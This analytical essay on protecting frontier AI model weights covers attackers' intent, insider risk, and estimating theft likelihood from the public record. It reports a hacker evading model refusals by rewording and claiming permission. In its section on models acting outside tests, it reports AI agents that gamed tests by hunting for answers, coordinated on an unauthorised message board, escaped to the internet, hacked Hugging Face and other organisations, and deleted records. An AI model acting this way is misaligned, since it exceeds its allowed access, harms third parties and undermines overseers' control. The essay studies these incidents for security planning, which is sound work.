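One developer's restraint matters less if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that they increasingly can. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and performed competitively with it on structured security tasks.

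Uren also describes a hacker with little skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. Together they flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around each refusal by rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with a free model on his own computer.

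This argument is persuasive for ordinary hacking but less so for weight theft, because Kimi 2.5 was worse than the leading models at finding and exploiting flaws, and a thief would need those skills against a well-defended network. A developer that holds back its best model probably does little to protect small businesses from criminals, but it may delay a serious attempt to steal another AI company's weights.

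A developer that fails to stop distillation may improve the tools available to people who want to attack it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that if distillers release their models openly, dangerous abilities will spread beyond any one government's control. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, trained Kimi-K3 partly on answers from Fable 5.

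In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted since December 2025. It concluded that a sophisticated attack no longer shows that the group behind it is sophisticated, because AI can replace much of the skilled labour that once set state operations apart. One Chinese-speaking espionage group, which included two undergraduates, ran an automated search for flaws in network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

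A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until it evaded detection. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, because the attackers then had to build new ones. An attacker who can automate that work may recover faster than defenders can respond.

RAND grades attackers by their combination of money, skills and staff, so if AI can do the work of specialists, some groups will move up a grade without hiring anyone. A developer whose defences haven't changed would then face more attackers capable of beating them. Cheaper zero-days would also make SL3 less reliable. Its two independent layers are meant to keep the weights safe even if an attacker uses an unknown flaw to get through the first, but an attacker with a dozen such flaws is more likely to have one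 for each layer.

All the hackers in Anthropic's report used its generally available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models. The restrictions and safeguards on those models may have worked, or the attackers may not have needed anything better. The report doesn't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and can't see what people do with models on their own machines.

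Releasing a model also helps defenders. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first partners to receive Mythos Preview, and they supply many of the clouds and chips that hold AI developers' weights. Once their customers install a repair, thieves can no longer use the flaw it fixes. There may be little time to make these repairs. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that their letter contained no commitments or deadlines.

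### Intent and the size of the prize

A developer increases the reward for theft whenever it trains a more capable model. The reward depends on how much better the model is than anything a thief could get legally, so a model that is no better than a free one isn't worth stealing. The developer chooses how capable its own model is, but other companies' releases determine how large its lead is and how long it lasts.

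The effect is easiest to see for a rival company, which has a lot to lose if it gets caught. Suppose a rival expects stolen weights to be worth $20 billion, and expects to lose $100 billion in fines, customers and market value if the theft becomes known. Stealing pays only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If the developer instead trains a model worth $40 billion to the rival, that threshold rises to 40%, and a theft the rival's managers would have rejected may now look profitable.

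Keeping a model private can also make its weights a more attractive target. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. In the blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi calls it probably the best model in the world and says its theft would be extremely bad. Outsiders can't buy access to Model 2 or distill it through a customer account, so anyone who wants it has to break in or get help from an insider.

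At least one criminal group has tried to gain access to an unreleased model. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used to extort hotel booking and financial technology companies. The group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its credentials, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

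This is good evidence that a developer's products can affect which industry criminals attack. It is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because the group might have been satisfied with a stolen login, which gives access to a model rather than a copy of it.

### Would closing other routes lead to more theft?

Anthropic's August risk report gives three reasons why weights will become harder to protect, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*:

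- Attackers have more places to break in as the company adds computing from providers whose security varies.
- AI models are improving faster than defences are maturing, so motivated attackers are becoming more sophisticated than developers can reliably stop.
- Theft becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes other ways of using its models without safeguards. It checks customers more strictly, limits their option to have no data retained, and makes distillation harder.

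The first reason concerns opportunity and follows from the company's own decision to grow quickly. The second concerns capability, which depends on the whole industry. The third concerns intent. It is the most awkward for Arnold's view because it implies that a developer can increase one threat by defending itself against another.

Defences against distillation lead an attacker to switch to theft only if theft becomes its best option. It isn't enough for theft to become relatively more attractive. Suppose a company expects to gain 30 from distillation and 10 from trying to steal the weights. If new defences reduce the gain from distillation to 5, the company switches to theft. But if it expected to lose 10 from attempting theft, perhaps because it has no hackers and fears sanctions, it would keep distilling for a gain of 5. As in the example with two targets, the result depends on the attacker's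 alternatives.

Criminals who want a model without safeguards can usually download one, so most have little reason to attempt something as hard as stealing frontier weights. States with the skill to steal weights needn't wait for distillation to fail, because they can steal and distill at the same time. The argument applies best to AI companies that now rely on distillation, particularly if a government would help them break in. These companies already have the chips and engineers to use stolen weights.

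There is good evidence that distillers switch between distillation methods. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that Chinese firms' systems automatically move requests to another access route when a US company blocks one. In September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that used a new way of bypassing encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, although Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company gave no hard evidence for this.

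There is no public evidence that a distiller has turned to stealing weights. So far, this is only weak evidence that distillers won't, because distillation still works. A company that can collect millions of answers through fake accounts has little reason to risk a break-in. Anthropic's newer defence rewrites the text that a model produces between actions to make it less useful for training. In mid-July it covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described its distillation defences as not yet highly robust.

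### When more attempts outweigh better defences

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer starts with a 0.20 chance of a serious attempt each year and an attempt has a 0.50 chance of success, so the yearly chance of theft is 0.10. The developer then improves its weight security, which cuts the chance of success to 0.40. Over the same period, it makes distillation much harder and trains a better model, and the chance of an attempt rises to 0.30.

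| | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Better weight security only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| More attempts only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

An analyst who assumed the threat hadn't changed would report that the chance of theft had fallen to 0.08, when it had actually risen to 0.12. The better security still helped, because without it the chance would have been 0.15. The other two decisions caused the increase, and the developer should count it as a drawback of both.

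The chance of theft stays the same if

new chance of an attempt ÷ old chance of an attempt = old chance of success ÷ new chance of success

Here the right-hand side is 0.50 ÷ 0.40, or 1.25, so the chance of an attempt could rise by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.25, before it cancelled out the better security. It rose by half, to 0.30. To offset that, the developer would have had to cut the chance of success to about 0.33.

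The chance of at least one attempt in a year can't exceed 1, so if the chance that a year's attempts succeed is 0.10 or lower, the chance of theft can't exceed its starting level of 0.10. A developer with defences that strong could make its model more valuable without having to predict how attackers would respond.

The chance of an attempt could also fall. If attackers saw the stronger defences and half of them gave up, it would drop from 0.30 to 0.15, and the chance of theft would drop to 0.06.

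### Deterrence and secrecy

Deterrence can work by making success look unlikely or by making attackers fear punishment. A developer can do the first by building strong defences and letting attackers know about them. It has much less influence over the second because it cannot punish a foreign state and must rely on governments to do so.

Punishing an attack also requires knowing who carried it out. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Anthropic's finding about sophistication supports this, because investigators can no longer infer from a skilled attack that a state was responsible. A state has less reason to fear punishment if it expects people to blame criminals for its attacks.

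Police action against criminals has had mixed results. Uren reports that in May 2024 an international operation disrupted Bumblebee, a program criminals use to deliver other malware, but it was back by October. Still, such operations delay criminals and make them trust each other less.

A developer could instead try to reduce attackers' interest by hiding how capable its models are. This is difficult because the developer has to describe its models to customers and investors, and its staff make mistakes. CNN reported that the first details of Mythos came from an unpublished blog post that leaked through what Anthropic called human error. A developer that explains why a model is too dangerous to release also tells thieves that the model is worth stealing. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical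 hacking abilities.

Secrecy also hurts outsiders, because they can't judge the danger from a model they have never heard of. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 voluntarily in its risk report, and thezvi praises the company for revealing so much that it could have kept quiet. A sensible compromise is to publish what a model can do and how strong its defences are overall, but keep the details of those defences secret. Attackers would still learn that the model was valuable, but also that it would be hard to steal.

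### The case for treating the threat as external

No developer can remove a state's interest in frontier AI. States want it for military, intelligence and economic reasons that don't depend on any one model or company. If Anthropic stopped training new models, an intelligence service that wanted the best weights would turn to OpenAI or Google. A developer can only affect how much priority attackers give it as a target, and the few companies at the frontier are probably all high priorities already.

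There is also a practical argument for Arnold's view. A developer knows very little about the plans of foreign intelligence services, and a wrong guess could leave it badly exposed. It can avoid guessing by assuming that a strong attacker will come and building defences to match. RAND did something similar when it set out protections against a range of attackers without predicting which would strike. If the developer treats an attempt as certain, it only has to estimate the chance of success, which it can test by hiring people to attack its systems.

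Assuming that an attack will happen is the better method for designing a data centre or deciding who may open the weight files. But the assumed attacker needs regular updating, because a criminal group with AI tools from 2026 can do things that RAND's experts in 2024 would have expected only from a stronger group. The method is much less useful for deciding whether to train a more capable model, keep it private or cut off distillers. If a developer assumes that an attack is certain whatever it does, it will overlook how these decisions can make theft more likely.

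## Threats inside the organisation: staff, contractors and AI models

Some of the people best placed to steal a developer's weights already work there, although developers preparing for a strong attacker usually picture someone outside the company. AI models can also be a threat. In 2026, several developers' own models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. A developer has more control over these threats than over a foreign intelligence service because it hires its staff, admits its contractors and trains its models. Its choices affect who or what gets near the weights and, to some extent, what they try to do there.

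Threats inside the company are not easy to control. An employee starts with a pass, a login and the trust of colleagues, all of which an outsider has to work for. The developer can refuse to hire someone, but it can't decide what an employee wants, and a person who was honest when hired may later fall into debt or face blackmail. If a foreign agency is behind the blackmail, the developer has no influence over the agency, though it still has some over the employee.

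### Vetting, access and monitoring of staff

Vetting checks a person's identity, work history, finances and outside ties, usually before the company hires them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the securities filing that Anthropic made before its stock-market listing in November. Anthropic says there that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company, and that it expects such attempts to continue. It also warns that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. A careful identity check may expose a fake applicant, but it can't show which employees will give in to threats years later.

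Vetting slows hiring, and strict rules turn away good candidates. A rule against close ties to China, for example, would exclude many honest AI researchers and might make those already at the company feel like suspects. This could backfire, because resentful employees are probably more likely to steal model weights.

Split authority means nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. Anthropic, for example, requires a second employee to approve access to its weights. A thief then needs either an accomplice or a colleague who approves the request without noticing anything wrong. Accomplices are hard to find safely. If one employee in 500 would help and the company assigns approvers at random, the thief has a 0.2% chance of getting a willing one, and any of the others might report the request. Careless approval is a bigger danger. Someone who has approved 300 harmless requests may hardly read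 the next one, and if approvers let through 90% of well-disguised requests, the rule stops only 10% of them. Reading requests more carefully takes more of the approvers' time and keeps their colleagues waiting.

A developer can also reduce the number of people whom a thief could benefit from recruiting or impersonating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access lasts until somebody withdraws it, while temporary access ends with the task it was granted for. If 100 engineers each need access for two hours a week and all have standing access, a stolen login from any of them works at any time, whereas with temporary access only about one of them, on average, has access at any given moment. Temporary access is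 less useful against a dishonest engineer, who can ask for the two hours.

That change was part of a security drive that began in April 2026 and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the targets required for returning to their usual work.

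Monitoring staff for signs of theft, such as downloading far more than the job requires, produces many false alarms because very few employees are thieves. Suppose four of a company's 4,000 employees plan to steal something, and monitoring flags three of them along with 1% of everyone else. Of the 43 people flagged, 40 are innocent. If investigators treat all 43 as suspects, they will damage trust across the company, but if they ignore most alerts, they may miss the thieves. Staff who know the company reads their messages may also become less willing to write down doubts or criticism, including about safety.

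AI companies have started hiring people with intelligence and law-enforcement experience. Constantin summarises a *Financial Times* article of 24 November 2026, which reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

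The companies have also restricted access to their offices. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones, with different rules for entry. Meta staff outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers probably protect ideas more than weights. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Its account shows that the companies are taking espionage more seriously, but not how many thefts the measures would stop.

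### The case of Linwei Ding

In 2026, a US court decided a case of AI trade-secret theft by an employee. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company's network to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own AI company. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

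In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of espionage because the evidence didn't prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

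On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, including his company. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing against his conviction.

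The judge's description of the theft is not very reassuring for AI developers, because even a disorganised thief collected thousands of pages over about a year. Vetting Ding when he was hired couldn't have revealed business ties he formed later. Limits on what he could open, or alerts about uploads to personal accounts, might have stopped him. Whether he was acting for a government or for himself mattered a great deal in court, but these controls would have worked equally well in either case.

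Ding took documents, not weights, so the case is only indirect evidence about weight theft. It also shows that a developer has little control over punishment. According to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received less than one year in total. A sentence that short may not deter an engineer who expects to earn millions from stolen technology.

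### Contractors

A developer has less influence over contractors than over its own staff because another company usually hires and vets the contractors. The data-labelling contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they had used.

Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The article also reports that about 50,000 people used the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors couldn't have screened out even the lower grade of chemical and biological attacker that Anthropic considers. Anthropic admitted that someone with harmful intentions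 could probably have found a job at one of these vendors.

Unlike for ordinary customers, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for all of these contractors' traffic. The system that should have recorded suspicious requests was off too. Anthropic later searched the conversations and had staff read the most worrying ones that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. However, Anthropic had left this group out of its February risk report, and it now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind.

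SiliconANGLE (2026) probably describes the April incident from the users' side, although some details differ. In this account, a member of an online forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Forum members found the model by combining that person's login with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up. An unnamed source said they used the model regularly, though not for hacking. If this was the same incident, one contractor's login gave access to people whom neither Anthropic nor its vendor had hired.

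### Who counts as an insider at a cloud provider?

Cloud providers' employees may be able to access the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term that, read literally, could include a technician who maintains those machines at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. One critic objected that the exclusion might then cover hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, who have both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, including senior executives at competing companies.

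An Anthropic employee has explained the company's position informally, while stressing that the decision belonged to others. According to the employee, the standard covers people at a partner company who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them, and added that the company would still treat a theft by an insider whom the standard excludes as a security incident.

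This answers the objection about the definition but makes the standard harder to meet. If the standard covers data-centre managers and executives at the cloud providers, Anthropic has to be well protected against the people who run the buildings and employ the administrators, and the critic doubted that it was. The other reading avoids this requirement but leaves out a large group of outsiders.

"Access" can mean several things. A cloud administrator might have permission to run a model but not to copy it to another machine, or to work on the weights only while the system logs every action. A clearer standard would state which of these permissions makes someone an insider. To determine whether the protection is good enough, someone would have to test what a cloud provider's technicians and administrators could copy. Anthropic can demand such a test in its contracts, but the provider decides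 whom to hire and which of its staff may enter the building.

### Models that acted outside their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, which use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. The agents went looking for the test's answers instead of solving it as intended. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report.

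| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service, which grows into an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline after an outage, and soon rebuilds it |
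| 8 July | Agents regain internet access, a day after the tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

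Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

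OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A testing partner had mistakenly left an internet connection open, while the instructions told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another case as serious.

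Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

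Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought the systems were simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with different evidence, and later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been too willing to cause harm to finish a task. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been properly cut off from the internet.

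None of these incidents was a theft of weights. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers and Claude was trying to complete hacking exercises, and neither company lists weights among what its models took. But a human thief with administrator access to a research cluster and hundreds of stored secrets would have been well placed to steal weights.

### How far training affects the threat

OpenAI's agents were an external threat to Hugging Face, like any other hacker, because Hugging Face hadn't trained them, chosen their task or switched off their safeguards. OpenAI had done all three, so it could influence this threat, and there is some evidence of how much.

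The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task legitimately kept looking for other ways to succeed. OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded similar behaviour during training, when agents got good marks after tampering with the systems around them. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI gave the agents the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers, and they became less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside the test.

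Anthropic tested the effect of training more directly by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model became willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models didn't behave as badly. A developer has far less influence over a foreign spy, because it can't change the spy's upbringing or orders.

But training doesn't give the developer direct control over a model's behaviour. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, a large improvement but still far too often. Each time, the models correctly said they thought the situation was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't warned it of misbehaviour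 this serious. Vetting a model evidently has some of the same limits as vetting a person, since good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

### A model as asset, tool and threat

A frontier model is both an asset and a tool. Anthropic uses its models to search its own test environments for weaknesses, and an attacker could use a model to break into Anthropic. Unlike a furniture retailer's customer database, a model can also become a threat itself, if it gets past the company's defences without anyone asking it to. In August Anthropic said that it had to guard against all three dangers: theft of its weights, people using models to attack it, and its own models hacking their way out.

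When an AI model is itself a threat, protecting its weights can also help to contain it. When OpenAI encrypted its research model's weights and ended researchers' access to the model, it made the weights harder to steal and also stopped the model from acting. No employer can do that to a dishonest employee. However, a dishonest employee is one person, while a developer may run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same faults from training. A model with enough access could also copy its own weights to an outside computer, though neither company reported this in any of the incidents.

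Standard risk categories don't fit a model that exceeds its instructions very well. Such a model is in a sense faulty equipment, which NIST counts as a threat, but unlike other faulty equipment, it can look for ways around a repair. It also lacks an attacker's usual intent. OpenAI's agents were clearly capable, but they were trying to pass a test, not to harm the company.

An AI model that poses a threat from inside the organisation is most like a human insider, someone with legitimate access who goes beyond what the job allows. Many of the same measures apply, including limited access, monitoring and a second approval for dangerous actions. For a model, "intent" has to mean whatever goal it is pursuing, with or without malice.

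How a threat is categorised affects who responds to an alarm. In late May one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and in June security staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and let it continue. The leaders handling the July outage didn't realise how important the message board was. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now adding rules for misbehaving models to its incident plan, including which teams must respond and who may stop a test.

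## Likelihood: estimating the chance of a theft with no confirmed precedent

Likelihood isn't a further factor alongside threat and vulnerability but the result of both. Over a year, it can be written as a rate:

thefts per year = serious attempts per year × chance that each attempt succeeds

If a developer faces two serious attempts a year and each has a 5% chance of success, the expected rate is 0.1 thefts a year, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is just under 10%. The developer can influence both the number of attempts and their chance of success but can't fully determine either, which is roughly Arnold's view of likelihood.

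A developer can lower the likelihood of theft without knowing what it is. If the number of attempts stays the same, halving the chance that each one succeeds halves the rate of theft, whether that rate started at 10% a year or 0.1%. But to decide whether the improvement is worth $100 million, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of the starting rate. The obvious source for that estimate is the record of past thefts.

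### The public record

A weight theft occurs when someone obtains a usable copy of a model's weights without permission while the developer is keeping them from outsiders. This includes theft by an employee and copying from a rented cloud server, but not leaks of weights that the developer has already given to outsiders.

The best-known leak of shared weights involved Meta's first LLaMA language model. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a copy online for anyone to download. Nobody had to break into Meta to get the weights. The case shows that sharing weights with many people is risky, but it is a poor guide to how well a developer can protect weights that it never shares.

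The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. This still appears to be true of frontier models a year later. *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026), an Israeli news article about the December security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the theft of their models only as a possibility.

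One smaller company may be an exception. NovelAI, a subscription service run by Anlatan, sold images made by a specialised model and kept the weights private. In October 2022 it announced a break-in at its code repositories. A discussion thread on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes a copyright complaint that Anlatan apparently sent to Google that November about people distributing a "leaked checkpoint". One commenter disputes that Anlatan complained about the model on that page, but the weights could have leaked either way. If the complaint is genuine, this was probably a weight theft, though of a model far from the frontier.

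Headlines can make the record look worse than it is. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry called *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), but the "theft" was distillation, which doesn't copy the weights. The same entry covers Anthropic's accidental release of 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, which didn't include any weights either. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April 2026 also got access only to the model, not its weights. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they gained access on the day the model was announced, partly by guessing its location from what they knew of Anthropic's past practice.

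### Estimating a rate from zero thefts

One developer holding frontier weights for one year is one lab-year. Six developers over four years would make 24 lab-years, a figure chosen only for illustration. If thefts happen at a constant rate *r* per lab-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* lab-years is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so

95% upper bound on the yearly rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

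When an event has not been observed, the rule of three estimates the 95% upper bound on its rate as three divided by the length of the observation period. For 24 lab-years without a theft, the bound is 0.125 thefts per lab-year. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no thefts in that time would be less than 5%.

The true rate could be anywhere below the upper bound of 12.5% a year. A rate of 0.1% would produce a record with no confirmed thefts about 98% of the time, while a rate of 10% would do so about 9% of the time. The record is therefore about 11 times as likely under the lower rate. This is useful evidence, but it can't settle the question for someone with strong independent reasons to expect thefts. At the upper bound, the chance that at least one of the six developers loses its weights next year would be about 53%.

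This calculation assumes that every theft is noticed and disclosed. If developers notice 60% of thefts and 80% of those are disclosed, only 48%, or roughly half, become public. The upper bound then doubles to 25%.

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper bound on thefts per lab-year | Chance of at least one theft a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.125 | 12% |
| Half | 0.25 | 22% |
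| A quarter | 0.5 | 39% |
| A tenth | 1.25 | 71% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A theft of weights may leave no obvious sign, and companies also keep quiet about breaches they do notice. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, lost source code and customer data to a hacker in November 2025. According to Nialler9's *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube*, the company knew at the time and contained the breach but said nothing publicly. The breach became public in July 2026 because the hacker revealed it. Similarly, *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the public learned of this only the following year.

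The share of thefts that become public probably also depends on the thief. A criminal who sells or publishes stolen weights creates evidence of the theft, while an intelligence service can secretly run them on its own machines for years. The lack of confirmed thefts of frontier weights is therefore much better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states.

### Why the rate is probably not constant

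Under the rule of three, a year of holding weights in 2023 counts the same as a year in 2026. This equivalence is doubtful because models have become much more valuable to steal, attackers now have AI tools, and developers have improved their defences. These changes push the rate of theft in different directions, and nobody can be sure which has had the most effect. If only the past year is relevant, there are six lab-years of data instead of 24, and the upper bound rises to 50%, even assuming that every theft becomes public.

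The calculation also assumes that thefts are independent. Several developers may use the same cloud provider or the same login software, so one flaw could expose all of them. Six developers with shared suppliers therefore provide less than six times as much evidence as one. In the extreme case where every theft hit all six at once, four years would provide only four independent observations, and the upper bound would be 75%.

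The developers also face different levels of risk. A rate averaged over six companies may be too high for the best-protected company and too low for the one with the most valuable model or the weakest security.

A single overlooked theft in the 24 lab-years would also raise the upper bound from 12.5% to about 20%.

### Evidence from near misses

Thefts are rare or hidden, but the steps that lead to one are more common. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with help from Anthropic's Claude. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) adds that they did this as part of security testing and reached private code. The case shows that a small team could complete the early part of an attack on a leading developer,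 although reaching private code isn't the same as reaching the weights.

An analyst can estimate the chance of a theft with no confirmed precedent by dividing it into steps. In an invented example, a capable attacker has a 30% chance of getting into the company's network, a 20% chance of reaching the weights from there, and a 50% chance of copying them out before anyone stops the transfer. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of success per attempt. The individual steps are easier to study than a complete theft because security tests and minor breaches provide some evidence about them.

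The steps are related, though, because an attacker skilled enough to get into the network is more likely than average to manage the rest. The 20% and 50% must therefore be estimates for attackers who have already got in. Using figures for average attackers would make the result too low. Near misses also provide no evidence about the number of attempts, since companies choose when to hire testers and spies hide their attempts.

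### Scoring a theft with the OWASP method

Many companies use scores instead of probabilities. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a widely used risk rating method in which an analyst scores eight factors from 0 to 9 and averages them to get the likelihood. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

The table applies the method, using illustrative scores, to two possible thefts of a frontier developer's weights, one by a state intelligence agency and one by amateur hackers.

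| Factor | State agency | Amateurs | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 9 | 3 | Fairly safe assumption |
| Motive | 9 | 4 | Plausible guess about intentions |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | The attack needs expensive resources |
| Size of the group | 2 | 9 | Guess for states, safe for amateurs |
| Ease of finding the weakness | 3 | 3 | Guess |
| Ease of exploiting it | 3 | 3 | Guess, though tests can help |
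| How widely known it is | 1 | 1 | Guess |
| Weakness of detection | 3 | 3 | The developer can test this |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.25 | |

Amateurs and a leading intelligence agency both get a medium likelihood rating, although hardly anyone would think they are about equally likely to steal frontier weights. The agency scores far higher on skill and motive but loses most of that advantage because there are few such agencies. The number of attackers is a sensible risk factor for an ordinary website, where any of them might stumble on a flaw, but one capable agency is enough to steal frontier weights.

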